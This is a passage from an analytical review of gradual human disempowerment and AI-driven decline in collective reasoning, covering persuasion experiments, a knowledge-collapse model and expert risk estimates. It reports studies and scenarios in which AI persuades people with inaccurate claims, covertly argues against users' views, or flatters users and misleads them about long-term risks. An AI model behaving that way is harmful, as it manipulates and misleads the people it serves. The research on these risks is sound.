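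The law could also fail without manipulation. If the automated decisions really are faster and fairer, voters could study the evidence and reject the law for good reasons, and voters elsewhere could reject similar laws for courts, tax offices and armies. After enough of these sensible choices, the state would no longer need anyone's cooperation. People might see this coming and still go ahead, because those in each country fear it will fall behind if it alone keeps its human staff.

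### Which steps depend on bad collective reasoning

| Step in the argument of Kulveit and colleagues | Does it need epistemic degradation? |
|---|---|
| Institutions serve people partly because they need them | No. This describes how institutions already work |
| Competition leads companies and states to replace people | No. Well-informed competitors face the same pressure |
| The economy and the state drift away from human interests | No. The loss of wages, taxes and military service could be enough |
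| Culture drifts away from human interests | Partly. Values can change without false beliefs, but manipulation speeds this up |
| Losses in one system weaken resistance in the others | Partly. Money and legal power can do this, and so can misleading the public |
| People fail to stop the process in time | Partly. Confusion is the simplest explanation, but people who understand a danger may still fail to agree on a response |
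| The loss is permanent | Not necessarily. Automated surveillance and force might be enough |

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real conversations with AI, also separates individual from collective losses. It uses "situational disempowerment" for cases in which AI distorts someone's view of reality or leads them to value judgments that aren't authentically theirs. Deferring to an AI system doesn't count by itself. Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that the study treats as more permanent and structural, and the study connects the two through competition. If teams of people and AI produce work that reflects distorted values, but do it more cheaply than people alone, more and more important work will reflect those values. Misleading a large number of users therefore leads to a loss of human control only if economic or political competition rewards the distortion.

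### Conflict and backlash

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that both arguments contain only reinforcing feedback, in which damage leads to more damage. Societies also have balancing feedback, in which damage provokes a response that limits it.

We can't predict whether damage will grow or shrink without knowing how quickly it is removed. Suppose that existing damage causes further damage equal to 10% of it each year. If protest, regulation and repair remove 15% a year, the total shrinks by 5% a year and halves in about fourteen years. If they remove only 5%, the total grows by 5% a year and doubles in about the same time.

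Jedlička thinks the public is unlikely to stay passive, judging by history. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike for rules on AI, and opponents of AI development have held hunger strikes and tried to poison training data. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled and may be better able to organise than weavers were. He imagines politics splitting between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, and people who have lost jobs or autonomy to it. He also doubts that disempowerment would be the same everywhere, because the European Union, China and the United States have such different institutions.

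A warning can also change the outcome it predicts. If enough customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Fear of losing control to AI might instead lead people to prevent the loss. Jedlička calls a sudden social change of this kind, caused by the expectation of a technological breakthrough, a "social singularity".

This objection to the idea of a smooth decline is good but slightly unfair to both papers. The "perfect storm" includes riots and wars, but only as events that make matters worse. A footnote in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* also mentions negative feedback, which holds an escalating process in check until some threshold. Kulveit and colleagues discuss revolution, and argue that a state with advanced AI might detect and stop one before it got going.

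The objection is weaker against the claim that humans would eventually lose control permanently. The Luddites lost, and Jedlička accepts that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. He adds that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order, perhaps permanently, and that societies which have corrected themselves so far may have been lucky. He can imagine events following the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupts them.

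A backlash can also be aimed at the wrong target. Jedlička points out that when a company lays people off, the public mobilises according to whom it blames, whether or not AI was the cause. A backlash in a society that reasons badly could therefore correct little. For example, angry voters might throw out a government that was trying to keep people in work.

### Whether everyone would lose control

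Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that the convincing versions of the argument for gradual disempowerment turn into one of two more familiar dangers. Either AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers or users don't want, or a small group of people ends up with nearly all the power. If human labour becomes worthless, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Most people could lose their influence this way, but it is harder to see how the leaders of the United States and China and the heads of the top AI companies would lose theirs if they could use well-aligned AI to predict what was about to happen. Davidson guesses that scenarios in which everyone loses control despite aligned AI are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

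Davidson also expects culture to partly correct itself. AI may produce most of it, but people with money will choose what to consume. People exploited by AI will visibly do badly, and others will copy those who are flourishing.

In the online discussion, one of the original paper's authors replied that this takes people's preferences as given, when culture forms them. Whoever produces most of the culture has a large say in what consumers want. The same author doubted that people with formal power would keep real power. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, although the king has almost no say in setting the taxes or spending the money. Another participant objected that English kings had not lost power peacefully, since Charles I tried to overrule Parliament and was beheaded. The objection seems right about the history, and it fits Jedlička's view that people who are losing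 power tend to fight, but the monarchy still lost its power in the end.

In a follow-up, *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit complains that readers often accept that AI could make people economically irrelevant but then "bounce off" what this implies for culture and the state. This may well be true of many readers, but it doesn't answer Davidson, who discusses the economy, culture and the state.

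The more important disagreement is about advice. Davidson assumes that powerful people will have truthful AI and will want its advice. Hugo Chávez could have consulted some of the world's best economists before imposing price controls on Venezuela, and most of them would have advised against it. A leader who doesn't want such advice can avoid asking for it, or choose an adviser who will say something more welcome.

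Davidson's attempt at the strongest case for gradual disempowerment depends on epistemic degradation. In this scenario, about twenty companies develop frontier AI, and hundreds more adapt it for particular customers. People increasingly prefer systems that flatter them and play down long-term risks, so companies supply such systems. Users then adopt beliefs that justify what they already do, for instance that nothing more than twenty years away matters. Their AI systems stay accurate on questions that anyone can check but mislead them about the future. Some people still want the truth and have rigorous studies to support their warnings, but others take the warnings as an attack on their status. The truth-seekers also use less AI, so their share of the economy shrinks.

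Epistemic degradation is essential to this version, because people with money and votes could stop the process if they understood it and wanted to. Most people might lose their influence even in a society that reasons well. But it is hard to explain how everyone would, including those in charge, unless collective reasoning had failed or the AI was misaligned.

### A society that was already weak

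Both arguments assume that society starts out working reasonably well. Kulveit and colleagues call today's systems "fairly aligned" with human preferences, although they add in a footnote that their argument needs only some degree of alignment. Someone could dispute this assumption and accept the rest of the argument. If public reasoning and institutions were already declining before people came to rely on AI, people would hand over decisions sooner and be slower to notice the consequences, so weak collective reasoning would be a cause of dependence on AI as well as an effect.

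Some evidence suggests that the United States is starting from a weak position. The share of adults at the lowest levels of literacy rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023, according to the National Center for Education Statistics. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that when a majority of citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the majority generally lost.

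Neither finding shows that the country's collective reasoning has declined. Collective reasoning depends on more than literacy, and the policy study found that public influence was low, not that it was falling. The study may even support Kulveit and colleagues. If American majorities had so little direct say in policy and the state still provided schools, roads and pensions, perhaps it did so more because it needed workers and taxpayers than because of elections.

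If society already reasons badly, that mostly changes the speed of gradual disempowerment, since the argument only requires that people have some influence left to lose. For the accumulative argument, it might mean that society is already near the threshold and that a fairly small shock would be enough to cause collapse. But a society that has reasoned badly for decades without collapsing may also be sturdier than the argument assumes.

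### From lasting to irreversible

Neither paper fully justifies the last step, from serious and lasting damage to permanent loss. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites COVID-19 as a local crisis that soon became a global one.

Interconnection is a good reason to think a collapse could be worldwide. It might also slow recovery, because no undamaged region would be left to help. But it doesn't explain why people still wouldn't have rebuilt after ten thousand years, and COVID-19 is an odd precedent for permanent collapse, because most economies recovered within a few years. A collapse would also remove some of its own causes. Deepfakes can't be made or spread without electricity, and survivors would have to go back to relying on their neighbours for information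 such as whether a well was safe. The scenario itself ends with irreversible collapse as a serious possibility, and elsewhere the paper allows for a weaker reading of its thesis, as "accumulative AI catastrophic risk", which fits the argument better.

Kulveit and colleagues have a stronger case because in their scenario the machines keep running. Every past tyranny depended on people, who could refuse orders, rebel or stop working. If an automated state needs none of them, the long record of tyrannies that fell is poor evidence that this one would. Sahoo similarly argues in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) that institutions come to treat human judgment as an expensive bottleneck and remove it, until people can no longer contest decisions. This is a plausible reason for permanence, but Sahoo also defines gradual disempowerment as a "permanent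 loss of human agency", so a loss that people reversed after a century would not count.

How permanent the loss would be depends on what form it takes. If people die out because they can't afford food, it is permanent. If they live comfortably but with little influence, it is permanent only if the states and companies run by AI shut them out for as long as humanity might otherwise have lasted. Those states and companies would go on competing and changing, and some of the changes might give people their influence back. Kulveit and colleagues explain why people would struggle to regain control, but not why they would fail at every later opportunity. They call the loss "effectively irreversible", which could mean that it lasts a few centuries or forever.

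People also disagree about whether comfortable disempowerment would be a catastrophe. In a comment on Kulveit's forum post announcing the paper, Matthew Barnett pointed out that the aristocracy lost influence through the industrial revolution and that few people regard this as a bad thing. But the aristocracy lost power to other people, which makes the comparison less reassuring. Whether a transfer of power to AI systems could be similarly benign depends partly on whether those systems' interests matter morally.

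These gaps don't rule out the label in its weaker sense, because the arguments still make some chance of permanent ruin hard to dismiss, especially for a state that no longer needs anyone's cooperation. They give much less support to the stronger claim that gradual decline leads to permanent ruin by default. Researchers with similar concerns label them differently. The conference version of the paper on disempowerment is titled *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) instead places accumulative risks beside existential ones and argues that they also deserve sustained attention, which doesn't require showing that the harm is permanent.

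Davidson argues that a gradual problem can largely wait, because people will understand it better once it starts and will have powerful AI to help them respond. This is reasonable for falling wages or a shrinking tax base. Waiting is riskier with epistemic degradation, because the later response would depend on the collective reasoning that had been getting worse.

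## How AI may weaken collective reasoning, and whether the loss can be reversed

Yang and 29 colleagues describe three ways AI could damage collective reasoning. AI can persuade and manipulate people. People can hand over their thinking to it, which psychologists call cognitive offloading. And people and AI systems can learn from one another's output until both draw on a narrower range of ideas. The researchers expect these processes to worsen one another. They also think AI could improve public reasoning to an unprecedented degree, though not by default.

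Most of the evidence comes from experiments on individuals that lasted weeks or months. The loss would count as existential only if damage to a whole civilisation could become permanent, which no experiment can test directly. The best attempt to reason about permanence is an economic model from February 2026.

### Persuasion and how fast it fades

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with increasingly skilled human persuaders. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. In the first two experiments, AI moved opinion about 14 points further than a chat about an unrelated topic did. Elite debaters, four of them world champions,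 moved it about 8 points further, even though they had helped choose the topics and done eight hours of paid research.

The AI systems won by writing more, with 294 words per reply to the debaters' 54. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). This is probably more worrying for collective reasoning than the 14 points, because people who can't spot false claims can't correct them.

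Most of the effect faded. The researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, and 2,782 re-rated their opinions. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about a seventh of its original size. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month. A seventh is still a fair amount to remain after one short chat, and people who use a chatbot every week might accumulate many such effects.

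Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something close to this. They built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 registered voters in three American states to use it. After four weeks, they secretly instructed one group's chatbot to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the conversation allowed. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point in a referendum. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points, when measured immediately afterwards.

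The hidden campaign's main problem was that basic income seldom came up. Four in ten people in the group never heard about it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page. Users whose earlier conversations had offered more openings did hear more of the arguments, but they were no more persuaded, and the effect did not clearly grow from week to week. Users in this group also rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did and were less willing to keep using it.

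The finding by Velez and colleagues is fairly good evidence against the fear that a company could quietly change a population's opinions by editing one instruction. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if a company trained a model specifically to persuade, which the researchers did not try, or if people asked a chatbot for political advice.

AI's ability to persuade can also correct false beliefs. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average, a larger effect than the open conversation in their own study produced. Whether persuasive AI harms public reasoning therefore depends on what its operators tell it to argue and what it replaces. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that much ordinary political advocacy is already selective or misleading.

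### Handing over the thinking

The evidence on cognitive offloading is thinner. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people given AI advice are less willing to admit they don't know an answer, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate.

It matters when people overrate what they know, because a society corrects its errors only if somebody notices that a question is still open. However, the result describes what people do while they have advice. To show a lasting loss, researchers would have to take the advice away and find that people still overrated what they knew.

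A 2025 essay-writing experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues came closer to doing this. Participants who wrote with a language model showed weaker connectivity between brain regions than those who wrote unaided, and most of them couldn't quote from their own essays afterwards. When they later had to write without help, they did worse than people who had never used the tool. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) calls this weak evidence at most. The study was small and short, and neuroscientists dispute whether weaker connectivity means impairment. People also naturally remember less about a task when they let a machine do it.

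*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) distinguishes asking AI to do a piece of work, such as drafting a reply, from letting it decide what one believes. The second, called belief offloading, is potentially worse because people build later beliefs and decisions on the beliefs they adopt this way.

Offloading can also free people for better work. Kallel and El Louadi cite field studies in which customer-support staff resolved problems faster with AI, and the least experienced gained the most. They also cite an experiment in which professionals wrote faster and better with AI. None of these studies measured what people did with the time they saved. If they spent it on harder problems and published the answers, collective knowledge might grow.

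### Loops between people and machines

The feedback mechanism is the hardest of the three to study because it involves many people and many AI systems over a long time. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that AI models trained repeatedly on their own output degenerate, losing rare cases first. Kallel and El Louadi treat this only as an analogy for the human case, since people have incentives and institutions that a training run lacks.

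AI could make people's views converge, or it could harden the views each person already holds, and researchers need to distinguish the two. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) lists them separately, as belief homogenisation and belief reinforcement. Yang and colleagues judge that AI is already causing homogenisation, but that fragmentation is only a possibility so far. The essays that Kosmyna's participants wrote with ChatGPT resembled one another more, which is consistent with homogenisation but doesn't show that the writers came to think alike.

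The best evidence on the feedback loop between AI use and public knowledge comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. In the six months after the release of ChatGPT, the number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites and to regions with restricted access to ChatGPT. Models learn from such sites, so programmers who ask a model instead of posting publicly benefit from earlier answers without adding new ones. Wikipedia shows a similar decline in subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute.

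But programmers may have moved the same reasoning into private chats and company wikis, where researchers can't see it. The knowledge would then be less public, but not lost.

### A model of knowledge collapse

In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) work out what happens if the decline is real and feeds on itself. They distinguish general knowledge, such as how diseases work, from knowledge of a particular case, such as what is wrong with this patient. A doctor needs both. A doctor who works through a difficult case learns about the patient and adds a little to what the profession knows.

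In this model, a doctor is rewarded when a patient recovers. The doctor's studying also adds to medical knowledge, but that mostly benefits strangers, so the doctor ignores it when deciding how hard to study. If AI supplies an accurate recommendation for each patient, the doctor sensibly studies less and treats this year's patients better than before. The profession learns less as a result, even though nobody in the model is lazy, deceived or irrational.

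General knowledge changes from one period to the next according to this equation:

1/X(t+1) = 1/[X(t) + λ_G × I × e(t)] + Σ²

People choose the effort e at which its benefit to them equals its cost:

Δ × G(X) × λ_I × g(1/σ² + λ_I × e + τ) = e^(α−1)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X | The stock of general knowledge: the precision (one over the variance) of the community's best estimate |
| e | How much effort each person puts into learning |
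| I | The number of people who pool what they learn |
| λ_G, λ_I | How much a unit of effort adds to general knowledge and to knowledge of one's own case |
| Σ² | How much the world changes each period, which makes old knowledge less accurate |
| G(X) | The chance that an estimate of precision X is close enough to the truth to be useful |
| g | How much a little more precision would raise that chance for one's own case |
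| 1/σ² | What a person knows about their own case without effort or AI |
| τ | The accuracy of the AI's recommendation about that case |
| Δ | The extra payoff from getting both the general question and one's own case right |
| α | How steeply the cost of effort rises (α > 1) |

Better AI raises τ. Extra precision matters less to someone who already has a good answer, so g falls and so does effort. Less effort makes X smaller in the next period, which lowers G(X) and reduces effort again, because detailed knowledge of a patient is no use to a doctor who doesn't understand disease.

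Whether this spiral ends in collapse depends mainly on ε = 1/(α − 1), the percentage by which effort changes when its reward changes by 1%. When general knowledge, X, is close to zero, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to X², and the effort people choose is proportional to X^(ε/2). If ε is greater than 4, chosen effort shrinks faster than required effort, so a society with very little general knowledge loses the rest. In that case, a society that starts with enough knowledge can keep most of it only if AI accuracy stays below a threshold, above which every society ends up with none. If ε is less than 4, better AI still reduces general knowledge, but not to zero at any finite accuracy.

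### A small numerical case

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose ε = 5, Σ² = 0.1 and 1/σ² = 1, and people are paid only if they get both the general question and their own case right. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that one period's effort adds very little to what people know about their own case, so effort varies with the fifth power of its reward. The community's size is set so that X stays at 5 without AI, which takes 5 units of new general knowledge each period because 1/(5 + 5) + 0.1 = 1/5.

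An AI system with τ = 0.5 now arrives. People's chance of being right about their own case rises from 68% to 78%. The reward for effort falls by 36%, so effort falls by 90%, and people produce only 0.52 units of new general knowledge. The next period's stock is

X = 1/[1/(5 + 0.52) + 0.1] ≈ 3.56

| Periods since AI arrived | Right about the general question | Right about their own case | Right about both |
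|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 97% | 68% | 67% |
| 0 | 97% | 78% | 76% |
| 1 | 94% | 78% | 73% |
| 5 | 84% | 78% | 65% |
| 10 | 77% | 78% | 60% |
| Long run | 0% | 78% | 0% |

AI makes everyone better off at first, so anyone who evaluated it after one period would recommend it. By the fifth period, people are worse off than before AI arrived. The rest of the decline takes hundreds of periods.

Small changes to the assumptions prevent the collapse. If τ is 0.4, people are right about their own case 76% of the time instead of 78%, and general knowledge settles at a level where they get the general question right 77% of the time. If τ stays at 0.5 but ε is 2, with the same starting point, they end up getting the general question right 94% of the time. The collapse therefore requires people to cut their effort very sharply when learning benefits them less, and Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate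 whether they do. Kallel and El Louadi expect the response to vary a lot between occupations, because doctors, lawyers and engineers have to consider their licences, reputations and legal liability as well as the immediate task.

### Turning the AI off

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, collapse is usually reversible. A regulator could suppress the AI's recommendations while people rebuild general knowledge, then allow the AI back with a permanent limit on its accuracy. In the example, turning the AI off after ten periods would raise people's chance of getting the general question right from 77% to 93% within two periods and to 97% within four.

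This works unless knowledge has fallen so low that people wouldn't rebuild it even without AI. In this model, that happens at an X of about 0.003, where people get the general question right about 4% of the time. The society would take thousands of periods to fall that far. "Collapse" here therefore means the state a society moves toward while it keeps using the AI. Anyone who argues that this would lead to an existential catastrophe has to explain why nobody would ever turn the AI off or limit it.

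Kallel and El Louadi point out that no company wants to make its own product worse, and that a country that leads in AI has little interest in an international limit on accuracy. They would rather improve how people share and check what they learn. In the model, better sharing always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely, whereas higher AI accuracy helps only up to a point. These obstacles could easily delay a response by decades, but it isn't obvious that they would last for the rest of human history.

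The model may also make recovery look too easy. In it, people can resume learning at full strength as soon as the AI is gone. In a real profession, the last people who knew how to diagnose without AI might have retired, and somebody would have to reconstruct the training as well as the knowledge.

### If AI also produces general knowledge

The basic model assumes that AI helps only with particular cases and that all general knowledge comes from human effort. Kallel and El Louadi regard this as the assumption most vulnerable to the evidence, and they are right about several fields. AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures are general knowledge, and AI has made comparable contributions in mathematics and weather forecasting.

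Acemoglu and colleagues consider this possibility in an extension where AI adds a fixed amount of general knowledge each period. More accurate personal recommendations still reduce human learning, and society can still settle at a low level of knowledge, but no longer at zero. If AI in the example above added 1 unit per period, a fifth of what people produced before AI arrived, people would end up getting the general question right 92% of the time instead of never.

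AI might also help people share more of what they learn, for instance by turning a doctor's notes on an odd case into a publishable report. In another extension, better AI improves the pooling of human knowledge, but the stock of knowledge still shrinks as AI becomes extremely accurate, unless pooling improves fast enough to make up for the lost effort.

The exception for AI-made knowledge works best where a machine can check the answer, as in the games, searches for algorithms and formal proofs that Acemoglu and colleagues mention. Where checking is slow or expensive, they expect AI output to become self-referential. Much public reasoning is about questions that are hard to check in this way, such as whether a welfare reform worked or who started a war. Mathematics and biology could therefore flourish while political judgment declined, and a single number for general knowledge can't represent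 that difference.

### From a few months to permanent loss

Between the experiments and a permanent loss there are several steps, and the evidence becomes thinner with each one.

| Step | Evidence so far | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| AI changes people's beliefs for years | Most of the effect of one conversation is gone in five to ten months | Following the same users for years, with repeated exposure |
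| People contribute less to shared knowledge | Questions on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter in six months | Data from many public sites and private channels, to see whether the reasoning stopped or moved |
| The loss makes AI's advice worse | No direct evidence across a society | Tracking the quality of advice in fields that rely heavily on AI |
| The loss remains after people stop using AI | One small study of essay writing | Comparing people and institutions before, during and after a long period of AI use |

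Kallel and El Louadi propose measuring how people's effort responds to AI by comparing changes in public contributions, such as documentation and shared code, between companies or regions that adopt AI early and those that adopt it late. Researchers should count people who stop contributing as well as those who contribute less, since the first group probably matters more for a collapse. This design would estimate how contributions respond to AI use, but it would not directly give the ε in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, which is how strongly effort responds to its reward. Short-run responses could also differ a great deal from those after a generation.

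The most useful prediction to test is that AI's advice will eventually get worse, because people who expect AI and human knowledge to improve together predict the opposite. If the advice stayed good for decades in fields where people had stopped contributing, that would seriously weaken the argument that collapse is coming.

History gives some reason to expect recovery. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful, and people later had similar worries about printing, the telephone and the internet. Kallel and El Louadi think this record should lower our initial estimate of the chance that AI will cause lasting decline. They also think AI differs from earlier tools, which stored or transmitted the products of thought, because it can replace the step of drawing a conclusion. The record is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, though it is still some evidence.

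Even decades of data couldn't show that a loss would be permanent, but *A sketch of AI-driven epistemic lock-in* proposes a mechanism that might make it so. Groups of people come to trust particular AI reasoning systems, defer to them more and more, and eventually delegate resources to them. Anyone who wondered whether to stop would ask the system they already trusted. This would explain why nobody turned the AI off, but it assumes that the systems never fail visibly enough to lose that trust, and that no group with a different approach does noticeably better.

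Other researchers are more hopeful that the loss can be reversed. He, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Systematically Rewires the Flow of Ideas*, argue that AI's hidden influence on ideas could have dangerous effects, which early intervention may reverse. *AI for epistemics* describes tools that would trace a claim back to its evidence and collect the best arguments on each side. But its authors suspect that most of the problem may be getting people to want accurate answers.

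## What a wider definition does to risk estimates and priorities

Nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance that a loss of collective reasoning would be permanent. Researchers have estimated the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe within a few years, but their estimates differ by a factor of hundreds, partly because they define "catastrophe" differently.

### What 272 experts counted as catastrophic

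For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 AI experts about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years.

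A catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. The experts thought 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of reaching that level if governments and companies took no new precautions. Their estimate for false or misleading information was 12.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.9% to 18.1%. Each expert also chose the three risks that concerned them most, and 21.6% included the loss of consensus reality, in which personalised misinformation leaves people without a shared picture of the world. Random choices would have given each risk an expected share of 12.5%.

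A loss of $100 billion is about a thousandth of what the world produces in a year, so some of these catastrophes would be endurable in Bostrom's sense. Saeri and colleagues did not ask what share of such catastrophes would ruin the future for good, and the 12.8% cannot be turned into an estimate of existential risk without that share. The existential risk would be about 0.13% if the share were one in a hundred, and about 0.0013% if it were one in ten thousand.

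The intangible harms matter even more for epistemic degradation. The scale covers ten kinds of harm, and for one of them, Saeri and colleagues' supplementary material includes a "global breakdown of truth and trust" in the highest level. An expert could therefore rate epistemic degradation as catastrophic without expecting anyone to die of it. Counting the breakdown as a catastrophe in itself raises the estimated probability of catastrophe, even if expectations about the world stay the same, because nobody has to explain how the breakdown would lead to mass death or permanent ruin.

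Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to put such different harms on one scale. They ask how many deaths would be equivalent to systematic voter suppression. Their top level includes both authoritarian lock-in and a million deaths, but they admit that lock-in might be closer to a hundred million deaths.

The experts' comments suggest that they used the scale in different ways. One expert, commenting on false information, described losses from scams as "well above the catastrophic $20B level", although the threshold was five times that. An expert commenting on the loss of consensus reality attributed much of the cost of war, trade disputes and COVID-19 to differences of opinion. The same comment warned of losing "the coordination mechanisms that prevent species-level catastrophes", which treats the loss of consensus reality as a risk factor, although the expert was rating it as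 a separate risk. Another expert was less worried, reasoning that people already believe so much misinformation that AI can add only limited harm.

### A much lower estimate

Forecasters in earlier tournaments gave an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 a far lower probability, between 0.01% and 0.35%. Saeri and colleagues point out that those tournaments used a much stricter threshold, 800 million deaths instead of one million. Their 12.8% figure for false information is about 37 times the higher tournament figure and 1,280 times the lower one, even though it covers one risk out of 24 and the tournament figures cover AI as a whole.

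The definition must explain some of the gap. Anything that kills 800 million people also kills a million, so a consistent forecaster can't assign a higher probability to 800 million deaths than to a million. But several other things changed along with the threshold.

| | Delphi study | Main forecasting tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | AI specialists, each on the risks they knew about | About half specialists and half superforecasters |
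| When | September to November 2025 | June to October 2022 |
| Question | How bad will each of 24 risks be? | How likely is a catastrophe from AI as a whole? |
| Threshold | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or severe intangible harm | 800 million deaths |

Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the main tournament recruited 170 people and offered prizes for accuracy on questions that would resolve in 2024 and 2030. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's forecasts. The top of the tournament range is 35 times the bottom, probably more because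 of who answered than because of the definition. Saeri and colleagues warn that their panel may have been unusually worried, because experts could nominate themselves and rated only their own areas.

The timing also matters, because the Delphi panel answered three years after the tournament ended, when AI was far more capable. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament ended in October 2022, which was a month before the release of ChatGPT.

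The way researchers collect and combine answers can also raise a figure. People who have to spread 100 points over five named levels tend to put some on each. Saeri and colleagues then report the average, which a few very worried experts can raise. If one expert in ten answered 90% and the rest answered 4%, the average would be 12.6%.

One comparison suggests that the definition explains much of the gap. Saeri and colleagues report that their results are within a factor of ten of those from forecasting platforms, citing a question about whether AI will cause a thousand deaths or $200 billion in losses. So forecasters come much closer to the experts when the threshold is low. But these forecasters are yet another group, and a thousand deaths is a lower threshold than a million. To measure the definition's effect properly, researchers would have to split one panel at random, give each half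 a different definition, and keep everything else the same.

Until someone does this, the two kinds of estimate shouldn't appear in the same ranking. A reader who saw 12.8% for false information beside 0.35% for AI killing 800 million people might conclude that misinformation deserves 37 times as much attention.

### Counting a risk factor once

If epistemic degradation is a risk factor, an analyst can include it in an estimate without widening any definition. Suppose that humanity faces three independent risks of existential catastrophe this century, of 10%, 3% and 1%. The chance that at least one of them happens is

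1 − 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.99 ≈ 13.6%

Now suppose that epistemic degradation makes each risk 1.2 times as likely, for instance because governments misread warnings and the public ignores good advice. The three risks become 12%, 3.6% and 1.2%, and the total is

1 − 0.88 × 0.964 × 0.988 ≈ 16.2%

Epistemic degradation therefore accounts for 2.6 percentage points. These figures are invented, and the multiplier of 1.2 is the hardest to estimate. The example mainly serves to show what happens if someone also lists the degradation as a fourth risk.

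| How the analyst counts epistemic degradation | The three original risks | Fourth risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it out | 10%, 3%, 1% | None | 13.6% |
| As a factor | 12%, 3.6%, 1.2% | None | 16.2% |
| As a factor and as a fourth risk | 12%, 3.6%, 1.2% | 2.6% | 18.4% |
| As a fourth risk only | 10%, 3%, 1% | 3.0% | 16.2% |

An analyst who counts epistemic degradation both as a separate risk and as a cause of other risks will count some catastrophes twice. A nuclear war that began because a government believed a fabricated report would appear under both nuclear war and epistemic degradation. Counting epistemic degradation only as a separate risk gives the right total, but the analyst must first reduce the other risks to what they would be in a society that reasoned well. Published estimates of the risk from pandemics or nuclear war presumably already include the effects of bad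 reasoning, so anyone who adds epistemic degradation to a list of such estimates will count part of it twice unless they revise the rest.

Adding a fourth risk is appropriate for any harm from epistemic degradation that doesn't occur through the other three. If epistemic degradation also had a 0.5% chance of ruining the future by itself, the total risk would rise from 16.2% to 16.6%.

A risk factor can still deserve a high priority. In this example, removing the degradation would lower the total by 2.6 points, while removing the largest risk would lower it by 11.4, the middle one by 3.1 and the smallest by 1.0. If all four were equally easy to deal with, the factor would rank above the smallest of the three existential risks. The four reductions add up to about 18 points, more than the total risk of 16.2%, because some catastrophes could be prevented either by removing the degradation or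 by removing the risk itself. A pie chart of "shares" of existential risk can't show this overlap.

About three quarters of the factor's effect comes through the 10% risk. If degradation made only the two smaller risks worse, it would add 0.7 points instead of 2.6. The estimate therefore depends heavily on which dangers depend on public reasoning. A pandemic probably does, since millions of people have to follow advice. An accident in a secret laboratory may depend much more on the judgment of the few people who work there.

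Even at 2.6 points, the degradation would be far too small to count as a catastrophe under the expected-value definition, because it removes only about 3% of humanity's chance of avoiding all three disasters. The entry *Existential risk factor* also defines an existential security factor, which makes catastrophe less likely. Someone who wanted to fund better public reasoning could call it a security factor and use the same arithmetic.

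### The example of great power conflict

Researchers have already dealt with one danger that is partly a risk and partly a risk factor, which is war between great powers. *Risks from great power conflicts* (Tse, 2018) compares it to tobacco, which isn't a disease but contributes to many. Health statisticians keep one table of deaths by disease and another of deaths by risk factor. A smoker who dies of lung cancer appears in both, so they don't add the tables together.

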